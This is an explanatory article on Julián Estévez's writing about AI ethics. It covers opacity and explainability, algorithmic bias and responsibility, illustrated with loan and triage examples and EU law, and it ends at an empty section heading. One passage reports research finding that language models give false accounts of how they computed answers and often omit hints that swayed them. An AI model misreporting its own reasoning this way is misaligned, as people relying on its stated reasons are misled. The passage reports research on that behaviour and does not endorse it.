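# Julián Estévez on AI ethics: bias, explainability and responsibility in algorithmic systems

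## Who Julián Estévez is and what he has published on AI ethics

Julián Estévez Sanz is an engineer and computer scientist who teaches artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of the Basque Country (EHU) in San Sebastián, Spain. His research is mostly about drones. He also writes and speaks about AI for people outside the field, and some of that work touches on AI ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies the harm AI systems can do and who should prevent it. Much of AI ethics concerns three complaints about systems already in use: people cannot find out the reasons for a system's decisions, a system treats some groups worse than others without good reason, or nobody is held responsible for the result.

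### Career

Estévez received a master's degree in industrial engineering from the University of Navarra in 2009 and a doctorate in computer science from EHU in 2016, according to *Author archives*, his author page on Mapping Ignorance, an English-language science blog run by EHU's chair of scientific culture. An undated Robohub biography, *Julian Estevez*, lists his Navarra subject as mechanical engineering. The difference is probably one of translation, since *ingeniería industrial* is a broad Spanish degree in which mechanics is a common specialism. The Robohub biography also describes him as an assistant professor, but he has since been promoted. Sessionize's *Julian Estevez*, a profile of the kind that speakers fill in for conference organisers, lists him as "Associate Professor in AI & Robotics". *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with JULIAN ESTEVEZ SANZ*, on EHU's research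 portal, lists him as *profesorado agregado*, a similar rank.

His research papers are mainly about engineering. science.eus' *Publicacions de Julián Estévez Sanz* lists 17 distinct works from 2021 to 2024. Seven concern drones, covering how a group of them can avoid collisions, including with the help of a cheap camera system, and how a drone can carry a hanging load without letting it swing. Three more deal with COVID-19 patients, three with teaching, and the other four with topics ranging from engine emissions to resin moulding. No title from those years mentions ethics, fairness or explanation, so the place to look for his views on AI ethics is his articles and talks for the general public.

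He also works as an adviser. On Sessionize he writes that he regularly does technical due diligence for venture capital funds and other investors, checking before they invest whether a product can do what its makers promise. He also assesses whether planned AI and robotics systems are feasible, and how well drones can work within practical limits such as regulation and military requirements. He is similarly sceptical in his article on drones in war, discussed below, where he spends several paragraphs arguing that claims about AI are exaggerated.

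In the same profile he says that the European Commission uses him as an expert on AI ethics and digital education, and that he contributes to efforts to make digital learning safe and secure. No Commission record of this has come to light, but that is only weak evidence against it, because the Commission uses outside experts in many roles, from members of standing groups to assessors of single grant applications, and Estévez does not say which role he has. HEInnovate's *Educating to Thrive in the Digital World* (2026), a webinar summary, gives his claim some indirect support. It introduces him as an "Expert on AI Ethics in Education" affiliated with EHU. HEInnovate is a programme for universities set up by the Commission and the OECD, so the organisers of a Commission-backed event evidently regard him as an expert on the subject. His own statement is still the only evidence that he holds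 a Commission appointment.

### The published record

Estévez's signed articles are the best evidence of his views, because records of his talks are the organisers' accounts of what he said and people use profiles to promote themselves. That leaves little evidence. Mapping Ignorance has four signed articles by him, all in English. Two are only about robotics, one on teams of drones that carry flexible objects such as cables and one on how robots find their way on Mars. The other two are about AI. One of these, *What does the “we don’t understand how artificial intelligence takes decisions” statement mean?* (2017), discusses the first of the three complaints, the lack of an explanation.

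His other article on AI, *The convergence of neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, published by Mapping Ignorance, is undated but probably followed the 2017 one. In it he reports that several researchers feared an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fall sharply, and adds that he "wouldn't be so sure". He was right to doubt it, since both spending on AI and the number of people who use it have grown enormously.

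In a longer piece in Spanish, *Drones, un aliado bélico inesperado* ("Drones, an unexpected ally in war"), Estévez Sanz (2023) describes how Ukrainian volunteers turned hobby drones into military equipment and asks how much AI had to do with it. It appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, on 16 May 2023, according to a repost by Unofar, a Chilean association of retired officers. Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, has a slightly longer version with references.

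Estévez says military drones use very little AI. He recalls the hundreds of headlines in 2021 about a drone that had supposedly picked out and killed a person with no human involved, and notes that the manufacturer's denial got far less coverage. The denial does not settle the case, since a manufacturer has its own reasons to deny such a thing. He also cites Juan Luis Chulilla, a Spanish specialist in military technology, for the view that armies often exaggerate and lie about what they can do. He thought that most likely none of the drones in Ukraine carried AI, but acknowledged that secrecy on both sides ruled out firm claims. His guess fits the first year of the war better than the period since, when both armies have fielded drones that use machine vision to stay locked on a target.

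The article gets closer to ethics when he turns to the United Nations debate over rules for autonomous weapons. He asks what legally counts as an autonomous weapon, since an anti-aircraft missile that heads for a target it has selected itself might already be one. A ban needs a definition, and a wide one would include defensive systems that armies have long used. He notes that the United States and China oppose a ban, and he thinks the automation of war looks unstoppable. He expects armies to pursue swarms of robots next. If the enemy shot down one robot in a swarm searching an area, the others would divide the area among themselves again. People would have programmed the method for doing this, but they could not predict the result.

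That raises the question of who is responsible for a choice that the programmers could not foresee. Estévez does not pursue it and ends instead with the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. The dilemma is that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, changing it is expensive and slow. Estévez draws no policy from this. A reader could take it equally as a case for early regulation or as a warning that early regulators will be guessing.

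| Date | Venue | Language | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2017 | Mapping Ignorance | English | Signed article | Why people say that nobody understands how AI decides |
| Undated, probably after August 2017 | Mapping Ignorance | English | Signed article | Neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI |
| 16 May 2023 | The Conversation, in Unofar's repost (Estévez Sanz) | Spanish | Signed article | Drones in Ukraine, AI in war, autonomous weapons |
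| 2026 | HEInnovate | English | Talk, as the organisers report it | Evidence for personalised learning |
| Undated | Sessionize | English | Self-description | His post, advisory work and Commission role |
| Undated | Robohub | English | Biography | His degrees and earlier post |

None of the three signed articles in the table discusses unfair treatment of groups. Brief searches of the Spanish science outlets Naukas, Cuaderno de Cultura Científica and SINC, and of the newspaper El Diario Vasco, found nothing under his name, but they could easily have missed an interview or a local talk. Mariel Estévez of Zaragoza, who also speaks publicly about understanding AI, is a different person.

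### Models, training and the loan example

The definitions that follow are general background, and the bank example is an illustration; neither comes from Estévez. Banks are a natural choice. Another writer in Telos observes that people once used algorithms for tasks like finding the shortest road between two cities, and now also use them to make decisions about people, including whom to hire and who gets a mortgage.

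A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, where an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote one by one. Suppose a bank has more applicants than money and wants to rank them. A very small model could give each applicant the score

s = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt payments + b,

with both amounts in thousands of euros a month. Let w₁ be 1, w₂ be −2 and b be 0.5. Ana earns 3,000 euros and pays 500 on her debts, so she scores 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Bruno earns 2,500 and pays 200, so he scores 2.5 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.6 and ranks just above her. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are *weights*, which set how strongly one value influences the next. Engineers call the constant b the *bias term*, an unlucky name, because it has nothing to do with unfairness. Here it adds the same half point to everybody and cannot change the order at all. A neural network, the kind of model behind most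 current AI, links a great many sums of this type together, and the largest have billions of weights.

*Training* is the repeated adjustment of those numbers until the model's outputs match the examples it is given. The bank has records of old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. For each loan, the model calculates a score, and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability of repayment; a score of 2.5 becomes 92 per cent. Suppose a past borrower with exactly Ana's figures defaulted. The prediction was badly off, so the training procedure shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a common textbook rule and a step size of 0.1, w₁ drops from 1 to 0.72, w₂ from −2 to −2.05 and b from 0.5 to 0.41, and the predicted probability for that borrower falls to 83 per cent. The procedure then moves on to the next loan and goes through the records many times, so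 nobody directly chooses the weight given to income.

If a clerk lends to people from the top of the list until the money runs out, the ranking is an *automated decision*, even though a person signs the letters, because no one reviews the individual cases. Such a decision can go wrong in any one of the three ways without the other two.

The first problem, unfairness, arises if the bank changes the formula to subtract 0.5 for anyone who lives in a certain district, because loans there went badly ten years ago. Bruno lives there, so his score falls to 2.1 and Ana overtakes him. If people in the district now repay as reliably as others with the same income and debts, their likelihood of repayment doesn't justify the deduction, and if most of them belong to one ethnic minority, that minority loses as a group. This is *algorithmic bias*, a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of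 people that the task cannot justify. The formula is still easy to understand, because the bank prints it on the application form and anyone who can subtract will see why Bruno lost his place. The head of credit signed off the formula and has to answer for it.

Now the bank drops the deduction and treats all districts alike, but a credit bureau has confused Bruno with another customer and reports that he pays 700 euros a month on debts when he pays 200. His score comes out at 1.6, and he can see which figure brought it down. When he complains, the bank's staff say the figures come from the bureau, the bureau's staff say they only supply data and the bank decides, and the firm that sold the software refers him back to the bank. Such mix-ups happen more or less at random, so no group does worse than another. But no one in Bruno's case has *responsibility*, the duty of an identifiable person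 or body to answer for a decision and repair the harm it does.

Finally, the bank fixes its complaints procedure and replaces the formula with a neural network that has forty million weights and processes every transaction in an applicant's account. Auditors check its rankings against repayment records and find no group at a disadvantage. The head of credit answers for each refusal and pays compensation for wrong ones. But when Bruno asks why he came 340th, nobody can tell him. The engineers could print all forty million weights and repeat every multiplication that led to his rank without finding anything that looks like "too much debt". This is *opacity*, which means that people cannot trace the outputs to reasons they understand. Its counterpart is *explainability*, the degree to which Bruno could get a true and usable account of the result. A printout of the weights would be true but wouldn't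 help him, and an easily understood letter citing his income might be false.

Real lenders face these problems together. The auditors can only clear the network for the groups they thought to test, so they could miss a penalty like the one on Bruno's district if it were spread over thousands of weights. A head of credit who cannot find out why the network ranked Bruno 340th will have trouble telling whether the bank owes him anything.

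## What it means to say that nobody understands how AI decides

Estévez discusses the problem of opacity in his Mapping Ignorance article of 14 August 2017. He links to six headlines claiming that nobody understands how AI makes decisions, and notes that they all concern deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. He asks what exactly engineers do not understand about these algorithms if they can get them to work.

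### The argument of August 2017

He starts with a single artificial neuron. It multiplies an input x by a weight w, adds the bias term b and passes the sum through a function called the sigmoid, written σ:

output = σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Large negative numbers give results near 0, large positive ones near 1, and zero gives 0.5. This formula turned Ana's score of 2.5 into a 92 per cent chance of repayment.

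Estévez says the output is very sensitive to w and b, and shows this with a video. To take an invented example, let x be an applicant's credit rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the bank lends whenever the output is at least 0.5. With w = 8, b = −4 and a rating of 0.6, the sum is 0.8 and the output is about 0.69, so the applicant gets the loan. If b is −5 instead, the sum is −0.2 and the output is about 0.45, so the bank refuses.

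Then comes what he calls "the shocking part", the universal approximation theorem. A hidden layer is a row of neurons between the input and the output. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons in it can approximate any continuous function, meaning roughly any curve without jumps. Estévez concludes that scientists know which outputs go with which inputs, and understand the mathematics, but "can't predict how the mapping and evolution of the tuning" will go, because the possibilities are infinite. He extends this to deep networks and warns that it could lead to undesirable results. Set out in steps, with the third one supplied because he leaves it implicit, the argument runs:

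1. A network's output depends sensitively on its weights and bias terms.
2. With enough neurons, some setting of those numbers will approximate any continuous function.
3. Training could therefore end at any of infinitely many functions.
4. So nobody can predict which function training will produce, and that is what scientists do not understand.

### What the theorem leaves open

The first step is true, but sensitivity does not make a model hard to understand. The neuron's output crosses 0.5 where wx + b = 0, or x = −b/w. Changing b from −4 to −5 moves that cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625, which completely explains why an applicant rated 0.6 is approved before the change and refused after it. An applicant rated 0.9 gets the loan either way, with outputs of 0.96 and 0.90.

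The second step rests on a real theorem, which Estévez states a little too strongly. The 1989 proof he mentions is by the mathematician George Cybenko. For a single input, Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considers sums of the form

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_Nx + b_N),

which is what a network with N hidden neurons computes. Take any continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1 and any margin of error, however small. Then some choice of N and of the other numbers keeps G(x) within that margin of f(x) at every point. Estévez writes at one stage that for any given function there is a network whose output *is* that function, but Cybenko says that exact representation is too much to ask. Loan decisions raise a further difficulty, because they jump from "no" to "yes" and a continuous function cannot jump. Cybenko shows that a network can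 make the region of wrongly classified points as small as anyone likes, but this result doesn't guarantee where those points lie. A bank would want to know which applicants they were.

The main problem is in the third step. Cybenko proved that a suitable network exists if there is no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, but his theorem doesn't cover training. He assumed that some continuous function can't be approximated and derived a contradiction, so his proof doesn't show how to find the weights either. In his lecture slides *Universality of Neural Networks*, Hutter treats the ability to represent a function as a precondition for learning it. He adds that some training methods can sometimes find the best possible setting, in which case the network can learn any function it can represent. Size is also a problem. According to an online tutorial in the Explainer Library,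 a network with one input and 16 hidden neurons has 49 adjustable numbers, and a complicated function might need an astronomical number of neurons in a single layer.

A result can be predictable even when the number of possibilities is infinite. There are infinitely many straight lines, but anyone who fits one to a set of points with the usual least-squares formula knows in advance how the points will determine the line.

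The theorem also doesn't determine whether people can understand the finished network. Estévez takes his diagram from Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In its chapter on the theorem, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, Nielsen builds a suitable network by hand. One neuron has a weight of 1,000 and a bias of −400, so its output is practically 0 for ratings below 0.4 and practically 1 above. A second neuron with the same weight and a bias of −500 makes the same step at 0.5. Subtracting the second output from the first leaves a block between 0.4 and 0.5, and the engineer can set its height with one more weight. Ten such blocks side by side follow a smooth curve roughly, and a thousand follow it closely. For the bank, ten blocks would amount to a table with one repayment probability for each tenth of the rating scale. Every weight in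 this network has an obvious purpose, so a network can approximate functions as the theorem describes and still be perfectly transparent.

Polynomials raise the same problem for Estévez's argument. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, yet nobody calls x² + 3x opaque for that reason. Cybenko notes that his sums generalise approximation by Fourier series, the sums of sines and cosines that engineers have used for two centuries. A polynomial with a billion terms in ten thousand variables would be unreadable, but the reason would be its size.

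### A better argument for the same conclusion

Estévez's conclusion is better than his argument for it. Two facts about the networks engineers actually train support the conclusion better than the theorem does. Very different settings can fit the same data, and no single weight in a large network has a meaning of its own.

The bank's three-number formula is enough to show the first. Suppose every past borrower happened to spend exactly a fifth of their income on debts. With b kept at 0.5, we can compare three settings of the weights for two people. One is a past borrower who earned 2,000 euros a month and paid 400 toward debts. The other is Carla, a new applicant who earns 3,000 and pays 1,500.

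| Weight on income | Weight on debt payments | Past borrower's score | Carla's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

All three settings give every past borrower the same score, so the bank cannot use its records to choose among the settings. But they put Carla's chance of repayment at 62, 91 and 99 per cent. Which setting training arrives at depends on the numbers it starts from, and engineers usually choose those at random.

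A loan officer would see at once that the third setting is wrong, because it rewards people for being in debt. A network with forty million weights would have no single setting that anyone could check this way. Asensio (2026), in *La inteligibilidad de las máquinas* ("The intelligibility of machines"), contrasts AI with a clock or a printing press, in which each gear has a recognisable function. A weight in a large network has no function that anyone could recognise by looking at it alone. Engineers can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer without changing the network's output, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. Researchers have also found that many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

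Estévez came close to this second fact in his article on neuroscience, also for Mapping Ignorance. He writes that a network's knowledge is stored in its weights and bias terms, and that until recently every new piece of knowledge meant retraining the network, with catastrophic effects on what it had already learnt. One would expect this damage if each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights and each weight serves many pieces. If each weight stored one fact, engineers could add a fact without disturbing the rest. Estévez doesn't connect this with the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions.

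The repaired argument supports a narrower claim than his. Developers can predict fairly well how a network's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. They have much more trouble predicting particular abilities and faults, such as how the network will treat someone like Carla.

### What training will produce, why it produced this, and what people are owed

"We don't understand how AI decides" can mean that nobody knows what training will produce, that nobody knows why a finished model gave a particular output, or that the person affected has not received a reason they are entitled to. Estévez explains the first, although his title and the headlines he set out to explain are about decisions. His article does not explain what makes it hard to find out why the network ranked Bruno 340th.

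People can sometimes understand how a trained model decides even if they couldn't predict what it would learn. For example, a decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Engineers don't know before training which questions the tree will contain, because the training algorithm chooses them based on the data. But once a small tree is trained, anyone can follow the questions that led to a refusal.

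Giving Bruno a usable reason is a separate task, and it might not require any knowledge of how the network works inside. The staff could run his application again with lower debt payments and see whether he moves above the cut-off. If he does, then "you would have got the loan if your debt payments had been 200 euros a month lower" is a true statement about how the system behaves, and one he can act on. Several such statements could be true at once, though, and the bank would choose which one to put in the letter. If Bruno learns that he would have got the loan at an address in another district, he knows why he was refused and also that the bank had no good reason.

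Ethical guidelines mostly concern what people are owed. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2022), in *Explicabilidad (de la inteligencia artificial)*, lists explicability among four ethical principles the European Union has proposed for AI, alongside justice, respect for human autonomy and the prevention of harm. European law goes further in some cases and requires an explanation. Papazoglou, in *AI and the end of reason*, warns of "an era of the absurd" unless regulators insist on AI that is both explainable and interpretable. That standard requires more than a letter about 200 euros, because a bank could write one about a network its own engineers cannot interpret.

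Estévez's later writing still focuses on how AI works. Estevez, Garate and colleagues (2019) set out to "demystify" AI in *Using Scratch to Teach Undergraduate Students' Skills on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about a school workshop. They write that most common smart algorithms consist of "simple rules applied to large series of numbers", and that a neural network "learns all by itself" once the programmer has designed its structure and set those rules. This is consistent with the 2017 article, since people write simple rules for training and training produces something nobody wrote. But knowing the rules doesn't explain a particular output. Students who work through the paper's exercises by hand can follow every step because their networks have only two to five weights. Neither this paper nor the neuroscience article discusses methods for explaining what a large network has done.

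### How far researchers can trace an output

Such methods have multiplied since 2017. Many explain decisions after the fact, without examining the system's inner workings, for instance by fitting a simple formula to a network's outputs and presenting the formula as the explanation. The trade site Casadomo (2025) called RExQUAL, from a research group at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, a key tool for opening the black box of machine learning. Páez (2025) is more wary in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático* ("Transparency, explainability and trust in machine learning systems"). He observes that there is little discussion of how far such methods can technically make a black box transparent, and he considers the common claim that transparency builds trust more an assumption than a finding.

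An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. A simple formula that matches the bank's network on 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about the other five. It may also be wrong about the reasons for the 95 matching decisions, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, the three settings in the table gave the same answer for every past borrower, even though one of them rewarded debt.

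To check faithfulness, researchers have to look inside the model and interfere with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Its neurons are hard to interpret one by one, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features" that tend to respond to recognisable things, such as a place or a rhyme. They then drew a graph of the features that led from a prompt to the next word. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". To test whether the graph matched what the model was doing, they replaced the Texas features inside the model with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

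That is good evidence of a real internal cause, and Estévez's article gave no reason to expect this kind of answer. But getting such an answer is far from routine. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs left out part of the computation. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A bank could not work that way with thousands of applications, each containing years of transactions. These figures describe the method as of early 2025, and the model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is now old.

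The same study found that the model gave a false account of how it added two numbers. When asked for 36 + 59, it used two parallel paths to get 95, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It probably learned that description from explanations people write, while training produced a different way of doing the sum.

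Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One such hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse. But a bank that asked a language model to assess Bruno's application, and then copied the model's stated reasons into his letter, would need separate evidence that those reasons influenced the refusal.

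## Bias in automated decisions and who answers for them

No article, interview or talk has been found in which Estévez discusses algorithmic bias or says who should answer for an automated decision. Colleagues at his university have written about bias, including Perez-de-Viñaspre, Arregi and Irigoien (2025) in the Basque-language paper *Adimen artifizialeko alborapena ulertzen* ("Understanding artificial intelligence bias").

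Some of Estévez's research concerns medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, where bias could lead to deaths. Mondragon University's list of joint publications, *Publicaciones en las que colabora con Julián Estévez Sanz*, includes two papers from 2022 on COVID-19 patients in Álava, the Basque province around Vitoria-Gasteiz. One analyses a dataset of real patients, and the other, from a conference in Tenerife, is about predicting their triage. A 2024 review in the journal *Electronics* covers machine learning as an aid to clinical decisions between 2020 and 2022.

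Those titles don't indicate whether the researchers compared errors across different groups of patients. A hospital would need that comparison before using any such model, because a single accuracy figure can hide a very large difference between groups.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

The following example is invented and unrelated to the Álava data. A model predicts which COVID-19 patients will become seriously ill, so that staff can keep them in hospital. Its developers test it on 1,000 patients from a city and 1,000 from the countryside.

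| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Became seriously ill | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 90 | 40 |
| Of these, missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms among the other 900 | 90 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model makes 100 errors in each group, so it is 90 per cent accurate for both. Its alarms are also equally reliable, since half the flagged patients in each group become seriously ill. But it misses 10 per cent of the seriously ill city patients and 60 per cent of the rural ones. Staff who followed the model would send those 60 rural patients home. Most of the errors in the city are false alarms, which keep a patient in a bed for a night or two.

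The problem also appears among patients the model did not flag. In the city, 10 of these 820 patients (1.2 per cent) became seriously ill, compared with 60 of 920 (6.5 per cent) in the countryside. A writer in Telos mentions a new technique called multicalibration, which requires predicted risks to match actual outcomes within each of many overlapping groups. If the model gave every unflagged patient a risk of about 1 per cent, it would meet this requirement in the city but not in the countryside.

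Developers can't always remove every difference of this kind. Let p be the share of a group who become seriously ill, m the share of those whom the model misses, and r the share of flagged patients who do become seriously ill. The false alarm rate f, the share of the other patients whom the model flags, then has to be

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m).

For the city, p is 0.1, r is 0.5 and m is 0.1, so f is 0.1, which agrees with the table. If rural patients were older and 20 per cent of them became seriously ill, giving them the same r and m as city patients would raise f to 0.225, more than double the city's rate. Where groups differ in p, an imperfect model cannot give them the same r, m and f, a conflict that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to in 2017. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter most. In triage, a missed case is usually far worse than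 an unnecessary night in hospital. For a test that leads to risky surgery, a false alarm might be worse than a missed case.

### How bias gets in

Such differences can arise because designers pass their own prejudices on to their programs, as de Robina Duhart argues in *Biases in AI?* (2025). But the rural patients could fare just as badly even if everyone involved wished them well.

Unrepresentative data would be enough to cause bias. Suppose 95 per cent of the training records came from city patients and the rest from rural ones. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, and a change that lowered the city error rate by one percentage point would do that even if it raised the rural rate by 18 points. A real difference between the groups, such as rural patients arriving later in their illness, would then have very little effect on the weights. The University of the Basque Country's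 news item *European controls to mitigate bias in AI healthcare systems are inadequate* (2025) gives a similar example from Iñigo de Miguel, who works there on law and bioethics. He says that if most of the people in a system's training data have very fair skin, it will not work well on darker skin. A system that judges whether a mole might become a melanoma could then miss a cancer.

Bias can also enter when developers predict a poor stand-in for what they care about. For example, a hospital may want to predict who needs intensive care but have records of who received it. If doctors short of beds turned away most patients over 80, the records make those patients look as if they didn't need a bed, and a model trained on the records will repeat the rationing after beds are free again. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because the testers would compare the predictions with the same records.

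The best-known real case comes from the United States, where health systems used a program to choose patients for extra care. The program scored patients by their predicted cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

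People also use the word "proxy" for a different problem, a stand-in for group membership. The bank that marked down Bruno's district never asked about ethnicity, but using the address had much the same effect. Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) treat discrimination by proxy as one of five forms of algorithmic discrimination. Another is the negative feedback loop, which arises from use. A bank that refuses everyone from a district never finds out which of them would have repaid, so it lacks the data to correct any error in its next model. In triage, patients whom the staff wrongly send home may become ill elsewhere, and the hospital will count them as successes unless someone links the records.

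A model that was fair when its developers tested it can also become unfair in use. A triage model trained on unvaccinated patients in 2020 would be applied to a different population two years later, and the change could be larger for some groups than for others. De Miguel says more generally that the more complex AI systems "change over time; they are not stable".

### Whether more data would help

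De Miguel questions the usual remedy for bias, a larger and more varied database, in a *Bioethics* article written with Guillermo Lazcoz of the Carlos III Institute of Health in Madrid. According to the University of the Basque Country, he doubts whether it is permissible to process large amounts of sensitive personal data just to see if bias can be corrected, partly because of the privacy risk. He also calls "simply throwing more data at the problem" reductionist, because it treats bias as a matter of code and data when it is also a social problem.

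His second point is strongest where the stand-in is bad. With ten times as many records of who received intensive care, the model would learn the same rationing more precisely. Faulty measurements cause a similar problem. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate how much oxygen is in the blood, were central to assessing COVID-19 patients. In a 2020 study of American hospitals, Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that the clips missed low oxygen levels in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. A bigger database of readings from the same clips would contain the same error. Aventin Casanova (2025) even lists an excess of irrelevant data among the causes of discriminatory bias, alongside poor data and under-representation.

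A good reply is that nobody can detect bias against a small group without data on that group. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 belong to a minority and five of those become seriously ill. If the model misses two of the five, the estimated miss rate is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent, so the model might be very good or very bad for this minority. With 40 misses among 100 seriously ill minority patients, the interval narrows to between 30 and 50 per cent. The hospital also has to record who belongs to the minority, which is the sensitive information De Miguel worries about.

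The same arithmetic is a problem for his own proposal that regulators test AI systems as they test new drugs, starting in a single hospital and extending the system to others once it has proved safe. Such a trial is a sensible way to catch a model that fails badly for everybody, or one that staff misuse. But a single hospital will often have too few patients from small groups to show that the model fails them, so the checks would have to continue as the system spread. De Miguel also wants mandatory validation after a product reaches the market, and he wants outsiders, including civil society groups, to be able to check systems themselves in secure environments. Those two measures seem more useful against bias than the small trial. The secure environments also limit the privacy risk, because checkers can calculate miss rates there without taking the patients' records away.

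### Who answers for a wrong triage

Suppose a hospital uses the invented model and sends home Miren, a rural patient, who becomes seriously ill that night. The developer, the hospital, the clinician and the regulator could each blame one of the others.

The case for holding the engineers responsible is that they decided what the model should predict and where to set the cut-off for an alarm, and they were the first people who could have compared the miss rates. If they didn't, ignorance is a poor excuse, since the comparison takes an afternoon once they have the test results. It is also a poor excuse that nobody can predict what a neural network will do. The engineers couldn't have predicted that the model would miss Miren, but they only needed to know that a model trained mostly on city patients might do badly in the countryside, which they could have predicted.

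The engineers object that they don't control the data or how the model is used. The hospital supplied the records, perhaps without mentioning a bed shortage. It may have bought a model meant for one city and installed it in every rural clinic in the province, or told staff to follow the score because the night shift was two people short. An engineer who left the company three years ago could do nothing about any of this.

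The objection is right about some cases, which is a reason to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled and could have found out. If the developer never measured the rural miss rate, it should answer for Miren's case. If the manual gave a figure of 60 per cent and the hospital used the model on rural patients anyway, most of the responsibility moves to the hospital. A clinician who saw that Miren was struggling to breathe and sent her home because of the score bears some responsibility too, but much less if the hospital allowed two minutes per patient and discouraged staff from overruling the model. A regulator who approved the system without asking for results by group failed at the one task the others could not do themselves.

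A division like this is fair to the professionals but hard on Miren, who could end up like Bruno, with everyone referring her to someone else. She can't be expected to find out who knew what about the miss rate. It would be better to let her claim compensation from the hospital, which chose to use the model and has her records. The hospital could then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault. The engineers would still need to know enough to run the check, which depends partly on how universities teach them.

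### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them. These include triaging emergency patients and assessing people's creditworthiness, except when used to detect fraud, so the Act covers both Miren's and Bruno's cases.

The *provider*, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned. It must also look for likely biases in the data and counter them. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. That last duty is the most relevant to the rural patients, though "where appropriate" leaves providers some room to avoid it. The Act also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but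 only when other data will not do and with strict safeguards. De Miguel approves of how carefully European rules control where and how such data are processed, but finds them less ambitious about who may verify that bias is being addressed, and at what stage.

The *deployer*, here the hospital or bank, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also ensure that the input data are suitable, as far as it controls them. Public bodies, and banks that assess creditworthiness, must examine the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system.

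As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for products. The dates in the original text may have since been amended.

Other laws govern compensation. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability, but a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in the software injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay compensation even if it was not careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Miren could use this directive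 against the developer of a new system, but Bruno could not, because the directive does not cover the refusal of a loan.

Both of them may have a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, already restricts decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the result. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but suggested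 that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be.

That would give Bruno his sentence about 200 euros a month. It would not help Miren much. She might learn that a lower oxygen reading would have set off the alarm, but she would need everyone else's results to discover that the model misses six in ten seriously ill rural patients.

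## Education as a remedy: students, teachers and engineers

Estévez has published more about teaching people how AI works than about any other response to its problems. Most of this work concerns a workshop for school students aged 16 to 18, which he and three colleagues described in a 2019 preprint on Scratch, a visual programming language in which beginners build programs by snapping blocks together.

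### The Scratch workshop

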